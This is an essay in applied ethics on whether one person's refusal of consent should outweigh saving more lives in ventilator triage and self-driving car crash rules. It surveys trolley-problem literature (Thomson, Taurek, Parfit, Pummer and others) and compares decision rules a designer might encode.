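# Individual consent and the number of lives saved in AI triage and self-driving car decisions

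## What does it mean for one person's consent to conflict with saving more lives?

Software may come to influence who survives in triage and crash avoidance when not everyone can. In both, the choice that saves the most people can impose a grave loss on someone who has not consented to it. Philosophers have debated such choices since the 1960s, mostly through hypothetical cases about trams. Doctors in Italy and France faced them during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some hospitals had more patients than ventilators. Engineers of self-driving cars have to decide in advance what a car will do when it cannot avoid a collision.

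Suppose a hospital has no spare ventilators. One patient, awake and able to understand her situation, will need hers for several more weeks. Two others would survive if they could use it in turn. The doctors ask her to give it up, though they know she would die without it, and she refuses.

Or suppose a self-driving car rounds a bend and three pedestrians are in the road, too close for it to stop in time. The car can miss them only by hitting a wall, which would probably kill its one passenger. There is no time to ask the passenger, so a refusal can count only if the passenger gave it before the journey started.

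### Consent, refusal and waiver

Consent is a competent person's voluntary and informed permission. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes it as letting competent adults permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights, which is why a surgeon's incision is not an assault. Refusal is the explicit denial of that permission. Silence is neither consent nor refusal, so the most anyone can claim for a sedated patient who has expressed no decision is hypothetical consent, meaning agreement that she would give, or would have reason to give, under stated conditions.

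A refusal also differs from a demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry gives the example of patients who insist on the next available organ instead of waiting in line. Their wish may be fully voluntary, but it gives them no right to an organ meant for someone ahead of them. In a waiver, by contrast, a person gives up a claim they do hold, such as a place in the queue for a ventilator.

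All of this presupposes competence, the ability to make the particular decision at hand, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* entry also calls capacity. Many of the sickest patients lack it. Some have left instructions for this situation, called an advance directive, which may name a surrogate to decide for them or state which treatments they would want. According to the encyclopedia's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* entry, the orthodox legal view is that a surrogate should follow such instructions. Without them, the surrogate should reconstruct what the patient would have chosen, and fall back on the patient's best interests only if that is impossible.

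An advance directive can therefore preserve a patient's actual refusal, while a surrogate's reconstruction of the patient's wishes is closer to hypothetical consent. Even a directive can be hard to interpret in a shortage. Someone who signs one of the encyclopedia's sample instructions, "do not discontinue life-sustaining treatment no matter what happens to me," may be thinking of a long coma and may not have considered that two strangers could need the machine.

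### Triage, software and crashes

Triage means ranking patients for care when there is not enough for all of them. Most crisis guidelines aim to save as many lives as possible, according to Indiana CTSI, a medical research institute. *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage* (Joebges and Biller-Andorno, 2020) lists the usual medical components: criteria for excluding some patients, an estimate of each patient's risk of dying, and a requirement to reassess patients later. Reassessment complicates consent because a patient who received a ventilator on Monday can lose it on Thursday. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* compared 26 guidelines, of which 22 discussed taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Fifteen recommended that a committee separate from the treating doctors make the allocation decisions.

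Decision-support software takes a patient's data and returns a score, a ranking or a recommendation for a clinician to act on. In triage, it could estimate each patient's risk of death and reorder the list whenever new test results arrive. A committee can depart from the list, but a ranking based only on survival chances does not account for a patient's objection unless a designer provides for it. A different kind of software would help surrogates work out what a patient wants. Kusterbeck, reporting on such tools, quotes the bioethicist Wendler's estimate that someone other than the patient makes more than 75% of end-of-life decisions. Even an accurate prediction of a patient's wishes is only evidence about hypothetical consent.

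When a collision is unavoidable, a human driver mostly just reacts. Schuster (2023), in *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, points out that a self-driving car's computer can compare all the possible courses of action and take the least damaging one. Future systems may also be able to detect how many people are in another vehicle, or even their ages. Schuster treats it as obvious that the car must always damage property rather than injure people. It is disputed whether the software may also keep the number of injured people as low as possible, and somebody has to decide this before the car is on the road.

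### Five situations

People say no to different things, and only some of their refusals cost other people their lives.

Refusing a treatment usually doesn't harm anyone else. A competent Jehovah's Witness who declines a blood transfusion may die, but the blood remains available to others. The same is true of a ventilator that a patient does not want. Boston University's *Rationing Ventilators* dismisses as a myth the idea that informed consent stops mattering in a pandemic. The exceptions are refusals that endanger or deprive others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent qualifies the patient's right to refuse when other people are in severe danger. It also raises the case of a drug that would help many people but never reaches them because no one will volunteer for the risky trial.

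Consent conflicts with saving more lives when a patient refuses to give up a ventilator she is already using. Taking it from her to treat someone else is called reallocation, or ex post triage. A post on a BMJ blog classes this as active killing, which is harder to justify than not giving a patient an unused one. But much depends on whether she has a claim to keep the ventilator. If she does, taking it wrongs her unless she waives the claim. If she received it on the understanding that doctors would reassess her, her objection is more like the demand of the patient who will not wait for an organ. The law is also unsettled. *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* recounts that Germany banned reallocation in 2022, but its Constitutional Court voided the whole federal triage provision in September 2025 because the federal government lacked the power to make it.

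One person's consent conflicts most sharply with saving more lives when that person refuses to be put in harm's way. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) describes a case she calls Transplant. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs, and a healthy young man who has come in for a check-up has organs that would save them all. The surgeon asks for his consent, and he answers, "Sorry. I deeply sympathize, but no." Everyone Thomson asked about the case thought the surgeon must not operate.

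The passenger's case is only partly like the young man's, because the three pedestrians have not agreed to be hit either. Whichever way the car goes, someone suffers a harm they would have refused. Anyone who sides with the passenger needs a further reason to think that steering harm towards one person is worse than letting it continue towards three.

Refusing a small risk is much more common, and it is a much weaker objection. Changes to traffic regulations alter accident rates on a large scale, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that hardly anyone thinks such changes need each citizen's consent. If they did, one objector could close the roads. But small risks add up. Suppose a software update adds a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for each of a million passengers and removes a three-in-a-million yearly risk for each of a million pedestrians. It would cause about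 one death a year and prevent about three, which is roughly the trade at the bend in the road. The difference is that this judgement is made ex ante, when nobody yet knows who will die. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, count informed consent and the acceptance of risk among the primary questions about such vehicles.

Someone may also offer to go without. If the ventilator patient says that the other two should have the machine, giving it to them saves more lives and has the patient's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* entry describes a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades, and another who is shoved onto it. The same number of people survive in both cases, but only the first soldier chose this. The offer also has to be voluntary. A patient who gives up her place because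 she fears worse care if she keeps it has not freely consented.

### Two kinds of majority

"Majority" can mean the larger group whose lives are at stake or the larger share of the public that favours some rule, and the two can differ. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, a survey of the British public, most respondents were willing in three of four scenarios to take a ventilator from one patient for the sake of another with better chances. Most respondents agreed, but the choice was between one patient's life and another's, so neither option would have saved a larger group.

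A rule can also be unlawful even if most people accept it. Schuster reports that most participants in the Moral Machine, a worldwide internet survey about self-driving cars, accepted weighing lives by number. German criminal law does not allow this, so a switchman who diverts a train away from a full passenger carriage and onto a few track workers acts unlawfully, though a court may excuse him.

### The switch and the footbridge

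Psychologists call a case in which harming one person would save several others a sacrificial dilemma. Conway's *What Do Moral Dilemmas Tell Us?* gives the examples of a swerving self-driving car and a doctor in an overburdened health system. These dilemmas go back to Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), in which the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track where five men are working onto one with a single man. Foot thought the driver clearly should steer toward the one man. It also seemed right to her for doctors to withhold a massive dose of a scarce drug from one patient if a fifth of it would save each of five others, but not to kill a man to make a serum from his body.

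Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch, and added a second case. In the second, a trolley is heading for five workmen, and you are on a footbridge next to a very large man whose body would stop it if you pushed him off. Either act would kill one person and save five. Most people would throw the switch but would not push the man, according to New Statesman (2025).

One explanation is based on whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Harm is a means if the rescue requires it, and a side effect if the agent foresees it but it does nothing to save anyone. Thomson's test is to imagine that the one person vanishes just before you act. You could still turn the trolley and save the five if the workman vanished, so his death is a side effect. But you could not stop the trolley without the large man on the footbridge, so his death is a means.

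By this test, the ventilator patient's death is a side effect, because the machine would still be available to the other two if she vanished. The passenger's death is also a side effect, because an empty car could swerve just as well.

Thomson herself doubted that the distinction was enough on its own. She imagined the side track looping back towards the five, so that only the body of the man on it stops the trolley from reaching them. Saving the five then requires hitting him, but it seemed to her that the extra track could not make a major moral difference. By 2008 she was arguing that the bystander should not throw the switch at all. The bystander also has no special duty to anyone on the tracks, whereas a hospital has accepted its patient for care and a carmaker has the passenger as a customer.

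In the classic switch and footbridge cases, nobody asks the workman or the man on the bridge for consent, while the young man in Transplant is asked and refuses. Thomson considers whether track workers accept the danger when they take the job, but rejects the idea because turning the trolley would seem just as permissible if the six people on the tracks were young children. The workman, she writes, "did not volunteer his life". People's judgments about the switch case therefore concern harm without consent, and may not apply to harm that someone has expressly refused.

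### Three rules

A designer who has to turn this into instructions can choose from three basic rules. Under the numbers rule, the designer has the system choose the option with the most expected survivors, regardless of what the people affected agree to. Under the veto rule, the system first excludes any option that imposes a specified kind of harm on someone who refuses it, and then saves as many people as possible. Under the penalty rule, overriding a refusal counts against an option, but a large enough gain in lives can outweigh it. In the simplest version, an option's score is its expected survivors minus *w* for each refusal it overrides, where *w* is a number of lives. If *w* is zero, this is the same as the numbers rule.

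The table applies the rules to the cases above, assuming that the one person always refuses, that only this refusal counts, and that hitting the wall has an 80% chance of killing the passenger. The veto covers harm as a means, and *w* is 1.5.

| Case | Expected survivors if the one bears the harm | Expected survivors if not | Numbers rule | Veto rule | Penalty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 2 | 1 | Move it | Move it | Leave it |
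| Car | 3.2 | 1 | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| Switch | 5 | 1 | Turn | Turn | Turn |
| Footbridge | 5 | 1 | Push | Do not push | Push |
| Transplant | 5 | 1 | Operate | Do not operate | Operate |

The veto rule's effect depends heavily on which harms it covers. As specified here, it does not protect the ventilator patient. A designer could extend it to the withdrawal of life support, and the patient would then keep her ventilator. Extending it to every lethal collision would leave the car with no permitted option, because the pedestrians also refuse consent. The designer would then need a fallback.

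The penalty rule has a different problem. A weight of 1.5 protects the ventilator patient, where moving the machine gains only one life, but it lets the surgeon kill the young man for his organs, where the gain is four. Raising *w* above four stops the surgeon, but it also stops the car from swerving and the bystander from turning the trolley. No single weight matches the common verdicts on both the switch and Transplant, because the numbers are the same in both cases. To respect those verdicts, a penalty rule must penalize some kinds of harm more than others.

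## Why might one person's refusal outweigh several lives?

The young man in Transplant refuses to let a surgeon kill him to save five strangers, and nearly everyone thinks his refusal settles the matter. Philosophers have defended that verdict in two ways. Defenders of rights hold that nobody may do certain things to him without his permission, however many people would benefit. Sceptics about aggregation hold that five deaths do not add up to a greater loss than one, so his refusal does not have to outweigh a greater loss. Rights protect him from the surgeon but might not determine whom a doctor should save with a spare ventilator. Scepticism about aggregation applies to the ventilator case too, but far fewer philosophers accept it.

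### Rights as limits

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, distinguished two roles that a right can play. If the right not to be killed is a goal, an agent should minimize the number of killings, even by killing one innocent person to prevent five murders. If it is a side constraint, it limits what the agent may do in pursuit of any goal, so the agent may not kill the one person. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, explains that a side constraint takes priority over the greater good rather than merely weighing against it. The veto rule, unlike the penalty rule, has this structure.

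Nozick based side constraints on the fact that people lead separate lives. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. When some people suffer for the good of society, the loss and the gain fall to different people, because society is not a further person who feels both. If a surgeon kills the young man, the victim suffers the whole loss and other people get all the benefit. "There is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others," Nozick wrote, in a passage that SuperSummary's study guide quotes.

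Nozick also appealed to Kant, who in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) forbade treating people merely as means. Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. The lender cannot agree to this, because the trick works only if he does not know about it. In Nozick's version, nobody may sacrifice or use a person for other ends without that person's actual consent. A ban on using people fits Transplant very well, but it offers less protection to the workman on the side track, because the bystander who turns the trolley does not need him to save the others.

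Thomson gave a more flexible account in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). On her view, a person's claim limits other people's conduct, and consent lifts that limit. A refusal leaves the claim in place, but acting against the claim is not always wrong. Thomson calls any such act an *infringement* of the claim, and a *violation* only if it is wrong. Infringing a claim can be permissible when it does enough good for the right people, and the worse the infringement is for the person who holds the claim, the more good is required. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson had argued that the bystander makes an existing threat fall on fewer people without using means that infringe a serious right of the workman's, whereas pushing the large man off the footbridge does infringe a serious right of his.

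### Taurek and the owner of the drug

Rights of this kind do not settle whom to rescue when no one has a special claim to help. *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) discusses this choice using Foot's case of a scarce drug that can save either one patient, whom Taurek calls David, or five others. Most people think that, special considerations apart, whoever has the drug ought to save the five, but Taurek disagreed.

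Taurek thought that if the drug were yours, David were your friend and the other five were strangers, you could give it to David without acting wrongly. But he argued that liking David could not cancel a duty to save the five, just as it could not cancel a contract to deliver the drug to them or an army doctor's duty to treat five soldiers with army supplies. He concluded that there was no duty to save the five.

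Some readers will think that favouring a friend here is wrong, so Taurek imagined that David owns the drug. Somebody urges him to give it up because five deaths would be far worse than one. David might ask, "Worse for whom?" Dying would be worse for each of the five, but it would also be worse for him. None of them has a claim on his drug, and Taurek held that people without a claim do not gain one by being more numerous. David wrongs nobody by keeping the drug, and the five would be murderers if they attacked him and took it.

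Taurek then argued that if David may save himself, a third party with no special obligations may also choose the outcome that is best for David. He accepted that this principle would even allow him to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, provided that the first stranger would have been free to make that choice himself.

If he had no preference among the six people, Taurek would toss a coin to choose between saving one and saving five, giving each person a 50% chance. He would do the same if the larger group had fifty people. He thought that deciding by numbers treats people like valuable objects in a fire, where five are worth more to their owner than one. He cared about what each person stood to lose, and nobody in the larger group stood to lose more than one life. In the same way, he thought, many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine.

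Taurek did allow that a duty to save the larger group could come from an agreement. In his example, a volcano erupts on an island where most people are at the north end and a few are in the south, and there is only one Coast Guard ship. People expect the captain to sail north. Taurek suggested that the captain may have this duty because the ship belongs to all the islanders, and all could have agreed in advance to save the larger group. Agreeing improves the chances of anyone who does not know where he will be when the volcano erupts, but islanders who already live in the thinly populated south do not have this reason to agree. A public hospital's ventilators are more like this ship than like David's drug. So even on Taurek's view, a rule of saving the most people could be legitimate for ventilators if people had accepted it before they knew who would fall ill.

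### Three replies to Taurek

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) agreed that David may keep his drug, but only because he is saving his own life. Parfit called this permission agent-relative, because it allows David to give priority to himself but does not allow anyone else to give priority to him. A stranger who loses nothing either way has no such excuse for letting five people die. David can also prefer to survive without denying that five deaths are the worse outcome. He is not morally deficient, because bringing about the better outcome would require too great a sacrifice from him.

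Parfit also thought that different people's losses could be added up. A person can sensibly judge that fifty headaches would be worse for her than one migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, the total suffering is about the same, though no one feels all of it. Someone who would still prevent one person's agony before many people's minor pains can give priority to whoever would be worst off, without denying that the pains add up. Parfit favored saving the five because "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He granted that giving David a chance counts in favor of Taurek's coin, but he thought the extra lives outweighed it.

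Kamm, in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), and Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), tried to reach the same result with a tie-breaking argument that doesn't add anything up. If a rescuer can save either Ann or Ben, their claims are equal and a coin toss would be fair. Now Cara turns up next to Ben, where the rescuer could save both. If the rescuer still tosses the coin, Cara's presence has made no difference, and she can complain on her own behalf that her life has counted for nothing. To give her life some weight, the rescuer should let it break the tie and save her and Ben.

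Taurek could answer that the coin does count Cara, since it gives her the same chance as Ann and Ben. Michael Otsuka (2000) objected that Cara's claim is no stronger than Ann's and defeats it only when combined with Ben's, which seems to add claims together after all. I find this objection hard to dismiss, but it threatens Scanlon's explanation of the verdict more than the verdict itself. Cohen (2014) notes in *Don't Count on Taurek* that many philosophers who reject consequentialism also think scepticism about numbers goes too far.

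These replies concern a rescuer who owes nobody anything special and can help without harming anyone. They don't show that the five have a right to David's drug. One can consistently think that numbers should decide who gets an unassigned ventilator and that the owner of a drug may refuse to hand it over.

### Thomson's third track

*Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson's later argument against throwing the switch, gives the bystander a third option. He can do nothing and let five people die, turn the trolley to the right and kill one workman, or turn it to the left and kill himself.

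Thomson argued that a bystander who wants to do a good deed, and could make the necessary sacrifice himself, may not force that sacrifice on someone else. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Trolley Non-Problem?* quotes her comparison with a man who would like to give money to Oxfam but steals someone else's because he doesn't feel like spending his own. So a bystander who could turn the trolley onto a left-hand track, where he himself would die, may not kill the workman instead. Morality does not require him to kill himself either, so he may let the five die. In the original case there is no left-hand track, so the bystander cannot sacrifice himself. If he would not have done so given the chance, he still cannot decently sacrifice the workman.

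Thomson appealed to consent in the case of bystanders who would have turned the trolley on themselves. An altruistic bystander cannot assume that the workman is altruistic too. If the workman would not agree to die, and has no duty to agree, the bystander may not kill him.

Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, found this unconvincing. The workman's death without his consent counts against turning the trolley, but so do the five deaths against doing nothing. Most people who would turn the trolley already knew that nobody had asked the workman. Shaver also thought that the bystander's unwillingness to die reflects on his character, not on what he may do. A president who dodged the draft may be in no position to call for one, but whether the country should have a draft depends on the reasons for and against it.

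William FitzPatrick (2009) objected that the appeal to consent begs the question, since those who would turn the trolley already think consent is unnecessary in this case. Di Nucci, in *Trolleys and Double Effect in Experimental Ethics*, conceded the point but defended Thomson's conclusion. He thought her argument depends instead on the claim that dying for strangers has no moral value. Thomson had written that no reputable surgeon would operate on a healthy man who offered his organs, and his life, to five strangers. If she is right, even a sincere volunteer's consent would not make the operation in Transplant acceptable.

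Kamm objects that imposing a burden on someone differs from demanding that they volunteer for it. A state may sometimes draft people who would not enlist and have no duty to. Similarly, Kamm thinks a rescuer may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else, even if she would not have done so had the trolley been going to bounce towards her. The person in the trolley's new path may resist, and may even send it back. On this view, a refusal can free someone from any duty to cooperate without making it wrong for others to act. By analogy, a passenger might be entitled to grab the wheel even if it was right for the car to swerve.

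### Refusing every harm but preferring one

Someone who refuses to be harmed may still care a great deal about how it happens. Pummer (2022), in *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility*, explored this with three cases in which a trolley is about to kill five people:

- In *Turn*, you can turn the trolley onto one man, which kills him.
- In *Hurl*, you can hurl him at the trolley, which stops it and leaves him paralysed from the waist down.
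- In *TurnHurl*, you can do either.

Most people think you may turn the trolley in the first case but may not hurl the man in the second, where you would be using his body to stop it. When both options are open, hurling him seems permissible and turning the trolley seems wrong, because he would surely rather be paralysed than dead. The puzzle is how adding an option can reverse both verdicts.

Pummer's answer is contrastive consent, which is consent to one thing *rather than* another. A homeowner might tell a visitor not to come in, but to take his shoes off if he comes in anyway. A visitor who walks in barefoot still has no permission to enter, though the owner has no further complaint about shoes. Likewise, the man can refuse all harm and still permit being hurled rather than being hit. Turning the trolley would have been permissible without his consent, so this limited permission is enough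 to make hurling him permissible instead. It would not be enough if both options were wrong, just as a victim who would rather freeze than burn has not given his murderer permission to freeze him.

The man might also refuse to choose between the two harms. Pummer thinks hurling him would then still be wrong and turning the trolley would be permissible again, so he could die as a result of refusing. If he is unconscious, a reasonable belief that he would have preferred being hurled is enough.

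Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, replied that people never talk like this and don't need to. If the man does not care which harm he suffers, Graham thinks you may obviously choose the smaller one. At most, an active preference for death over paralysis could rule that out. But if hurling him would only break his arm, you may not kill him instead, even if he asks you to.

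Both views count against a system that records only a yes or a no. A patient may refuse to give up her ventilator but still prefer a weaker breathing device to none if the hospital is going to take the ventilator anyway. A passenger may refuse every crash but prefer hitting a fence to hitting a lorry. On Pummer's account, stating such a preference does not withdraw the refusal.

### The larger group has not consented either

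The five people on the track have not agreed to die either, so a lack of consent might seem to count five times over against letting the trolley run on. A defender of the veto rule has to find a difference that gives the workman's refusal more force than theirs.

Thomson found the reason in the difference between killing and letting die. The five have a claim that the bystander not kill them, and he respects it by doing nothing. They have no claim that he save them at the workman's expense. A driver whose brakes fail is in a different position. In an example that Kamm quotes, he can go straight on into five people, steer right into one, or steer left and kill himself. If he takes his hands off the wheel, he kills the five rather than merely letting them die. Unless he kills himself, he will kill someone unwilling, so Thomson thought he should steer left. If he would not or could not, she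 thought he must steer into the one.

Kamm argues that this gives drivers too much freedom. Suppose a trolley driver will kill five people unless he presses a button that topples a man from a bridge into the trolley's path. Toppling the man still seems wrong. She thinks the same of setting off a bomb that would stop the trolley but kill someone nearby with a fragment. So even an agent who will kill someone whatever he does has to consider how he causes the death.

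A second possible difference is that the man on the bridge is used as a brake, while nobody uses the five for anything. But it is hard to say what counts as use. Simon Fitzpatrick (2014) points out in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* that whoever pushes the man needs him to stop the trolley but does not need him to get hurt. By a strict definition of intention, his death would be a side effect too. The philosopher Warren Quinn avoided this problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim to achieve something. That question suits a designer better because the answer depends on what the victim's body contributes to the plan, not on whether anyone wants him dead.

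Refusals also differ in whether the person was already entitled to what is at stake. David refuses to give up something that is his, whereas the five were never entitled to what they object to going without. The table shows how these differences apply when a hospital or a car overrides one person's refusal in order to save several others.

| Who refuses | Is it killing one against letting others die? | Prior entitlement? | Used as a means? |
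|---|---|---|---|
| Patient on a ventilator | Disputed | Depends on the terms of treatment | No |
| Patient who wants an unassigned ventilator | No, the hospital lets someone die either way | No more than the others | No |
| Bystander on the pavement | No, the car kills either way | No more than those in the road | No |
| Passenger | No, the car kills either way | Perhaps, as owner or customer | No |

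The patient on a ventilator has the best case of the four. But even if the terms of her treatment entitle her to keep the machine, people disagree about whether switching it off is killing her. If it is, the hospital would be killing one patient to avoid letting two die. Someone who thinks the hospital is only taking back equipment it lent her will see a choice about whom to rescue, and in that choice the replies to Taurek favour saving the two.

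A passenger who owns his self-driving car is not in the same position as David, who owns his drug. David only lets the five die by keeping the drug, whereas the passenger's car would run the pedestrians over, and owning the car gives him no right to have it kill them. The passenger is also not quite in the position of Thomson's driver, since he is not steering, and it is unclear whether he would have a driver's duty to sacrifice himself.

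Whether the car may be diverted onto the bystander on the pavement depends largely on who makes the decision. The car that threatens the three pedestrians kills somebody whichever way it goes. An outside operator who could divert it by remote control would be in the position of the bystander at the switch, and by Thomson's later reasoning should not divert it onto a person who refuses.

### Unreasonable refusals

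People can refuse very small burdens as well as large ones, so a veto rule that honoured every refusal would let five people die to spare one person a minor injury. Shaver imagines saving five people by blackening someone's toenail, and thinks you must do it even if you would not have accepted the same injury yourself. Kamm describes a person who refuses to throw a spare life preserver to five drowning people. She thinks it would be permissible to throw it for him, because he is wrong to refuse.

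One reply is to restrict the veto to harms that a person has no duty to bear. Pummer gives a less obvious example of such a duty. A trolley is about to kill ten people, and you can save them either by turning it onto two others, A and B, which kills both, or by hurling only A at it, which paralyses A. A refuses to be hurled. But if the choice were A's, A would have a duty to choose being hurled over turning the trolley, since that is better for A and spares B's life. Pummer therefore thinks A's refusal does not count, provided that others may enforce the duty.

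Even with this restriction, designers must decide how large a loss a person must accept. Taurek did not think anyone should give up an arm to save his life, and he admitted that he did not know how to reconcile people who disagreed about this. Some hospital cases are easier. A patient who refuses to move to an equally good ward, although two others need her bed, is much like the man with the life preserver, while a patient who would die without her ventilator is in a different position.

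Shaver questions the restriction, arguing that even if the workman has no duty to give up his life, it does not follow that nobody may take it to save five people. A ban on taking it needs a separate argument, and the appeals to killing, use and entitlement are attempts to provide one.

### Very large numbers

Absolute protection becomes hard to accept as the number of deaths rises. The Bleeding Heart Libertarians post agrees with Thomson that one person should not be killed to save five. Its author hesitates to kill one man even to save 500, but does not know what to say if the number gets high enough. Taurek's coin flip runs into the same problem when Sanders applies it to a choice between one person and ten billion. In a footnote, Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual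 rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, accuses him of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may show that rights count against the greater good without showing that they always outweigh it.

Threshold views are a compromise in which a constraint holds until the number of lives at stake passes some limit, after which saving them takes priority. If the limit for using someone as a means is a net gain of 1,000 lives, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five or five hundred, but may do so to save 2,000. When one person refuses, this gives the same results as a penalty rule with *w* set at 1,000. The two can differ when several people refuse. If a plan would kill three people who refuse and save 2,000 others, the net gain is 1,997 lives. A fixed threshold of 1,000 allows the plan, but a penalty of 1,000 for each refusal totals 3,000 and rules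 it out.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objected in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any particular limit looks arbitrary. Small changes near the limit also have strange effects. If the gain falls one life short, the surgeon must let everyone die, but if two more people are in danger, the killing becomes permissible. Defenders can reply that many real distinctions have vague boundaries, which is a fair answer in philosophy, but software needs an exact number.

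A veto rule also needs a limit on probability. Graham points out that people may drive to the pharmacy for headache tablets even though this puts others at a tiny risk of death.

In a single emergency, the choice between an absolute veto and a very high threshold hardly matters. Two patients waiting for a ventilator, or three pedestrians in the road, are far below a threshold of 1,000. The numbers become that large only when a designer counts all the patients or crashes that one rule will govern over the years.

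## Can saving more people be justified without anyone's actual consent?

A hospital or carmaker that sets one rule for years of shortages or crashes cannot ask permission from the people who will die under it, because nobody yet knows who they are. Some philosophers think permission is unnecessary because more lives count for more. Others argue that a kind of consent supports a rule of saving the most people, because everyone would have had reason to agree to it beforehand.

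### Adding up lives but not headaches

The direct argument for saving more people, which doesn't depend on anyone's consent, is Parfit's reply to Taurek. Parfit argues that more lives count for more because each life counts equally. The person who loses out cannot complain that she was ignored, because her life counted as much as anyone else's.

Adding up claims can go too far, though. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) imagines a public health manager who can either prevent one young adult's death from appendicitis or spare many people something less serious. If every claim adds to the total, some number of mild headaches must outweigh the death. Voorhoeve thinks that no number of headaches could, but that enough cases of paraplegia could. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing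 list, 64% agreed with both judgments. Another 31% would save the one life in both cases, and 4% thought that enough cases of either ailment could outweigh a death. Voorhoeve acknowledges that these respondents were not typical of the public.

The majority's answers fit limited aggregation, the view that claims may be added together only if they are close enough in strength to the strongest competing claim. In Voorhoeve's version, a person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. A weaker claim counts if the person who has it would be permitted to use her own resources to help herself rather than the stranger with the strongest competing claim. She may save herself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, but she may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so paraplegia counts against a death and a headache does not. The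 manager then satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count.

All three patients in the ventilator case would die without the machine, so all their claims count and the two outweigh the one. Limited aggregation makes more difference in crashes, where the possible harms range from dented doors to deaths. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen describes a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or cause a rock slide that would destroy a thousand parked cars. Kauppinen thinks the driver should cause the rock slide, because the owners' losses are too slight to count against the risk to the cyclist's arm.

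Critics object that an option nobody takes can change what the manager ought to do. Suppose that losing a finger counts against paraplegia but not against death, that a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and that a billion lost fingers outweigh the thousand cases of paraplegia. If the manager must choose between preventing the paraplegias and saving the fingers, he should save the fingers. But if saving the one life is a third option, the fingers no longer count, and he should prevent the paraplegias. Software that compared these options two at a time would rank them in a circle, with the fingers above the paraplegias, the paraplegias above the life, and the life above the fingers.

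Voorhoeve replies that promises work in the same way. You may keep your spare room empty rather than take in an asylum seeker. If a friend you promised a stay then asks for the room, you may no longer keep it empty, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker, so the friend's request matters even though you do not grant it. Patrick Tomlin has raised further problems about the view's consistency, and Mann's *The relevance view* defends it against them. Tomlin's objections do not affect a plain choice between one death and five.

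The argument has a limited scope. Voorhoeve considers only public action against harms that nobody caused, and Kauppinen accepts that minimizing harm can be wrong if it violates someone's rights. Neither position permits the surgeon in Transplant to kill the young man, so anyone who thinks saving more people can justify overriding a right needs a further argument. An appeal to what people would have agreed to is meant to provide one.

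### Six people who do not know their places

Suppose a disaster will leave one of six people in one place and the other five in another, and rescuers will be able to reach only one place. Nobody knows who will be where, and each person has the same chance of being alone. The six people have to choose a rule for the rescuers now.

| Rule | Each person's chance of dying | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
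| Save the five | 1 in 6 (17%) | 1 |
| Hold a lottery that gives the five a 5 in 6 chance | 5 in 18 (28%) | 1.7 |
| Toss a coin | 1 in 2 (50%) | 3 |
| Save the one | 5 in 6 (83%) | 5 |

Each of the six people has reason to choose the first rule, even if she cares only about her own survival. None of them has to think that five deaths are worse than one. Even Taurek, who denied any general duty to save the larger group, accepted that an agreement of this kind could create a duty to do so.

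Real people usually know something about where they will end up, so they can tailor rules to suit themselves. A thought experiment called the *veil of ignorance* prevents this by having people choose rules without knowing who they will be. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi used a version in which the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone affected, and argued that she would pick the rule with the highest average well-being. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls denied his choosers any knowledge of the odds and argued that they would therefore guard against the worst position they might occupy, a strategy called maximin. Rawls was choosing principles for the main institutions of a society, but others have extended his reasoning to emergencies.

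Harsanyi's chooser would save the five. Maximin alone does not settle the choice, because the worst-off person dies under either rule. If we break ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, maximin also favours saving the five, since that person lives only if the rescuers go to the larger group.

The two approaches give different answers when people face different risks. Suppose a car will hit five pedestrians if it goes straight, each with a 60% chance of dying. If it swerves, it will hit one person, who has a 90% chance of dying. Harsanyi's chooser would have the car swerve, because that causes 0.9 expected deaths instead of 3. A designer who applied maximin to survival chances would keep it going straight, because the worst-off person would then have a 40% chance of living instead of 10%.

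*The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) describes the same split among writers on crash rules. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that self-interest gives everyone a reason to want all cars to minimize harm. Derek Leben argues that people behind the veil of ignorance would protect whoever is most vulnerable in a crash. Geoff Keeling replies that Leben's rule is not the rational choice, and the example supports him. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six would have a 15% chance of dying if the car swerved and a 50% chance if it went straight. A follower of Rawls can insist that choosers should not know the odds, but then has to explain why a designer who knows them should ignore them.

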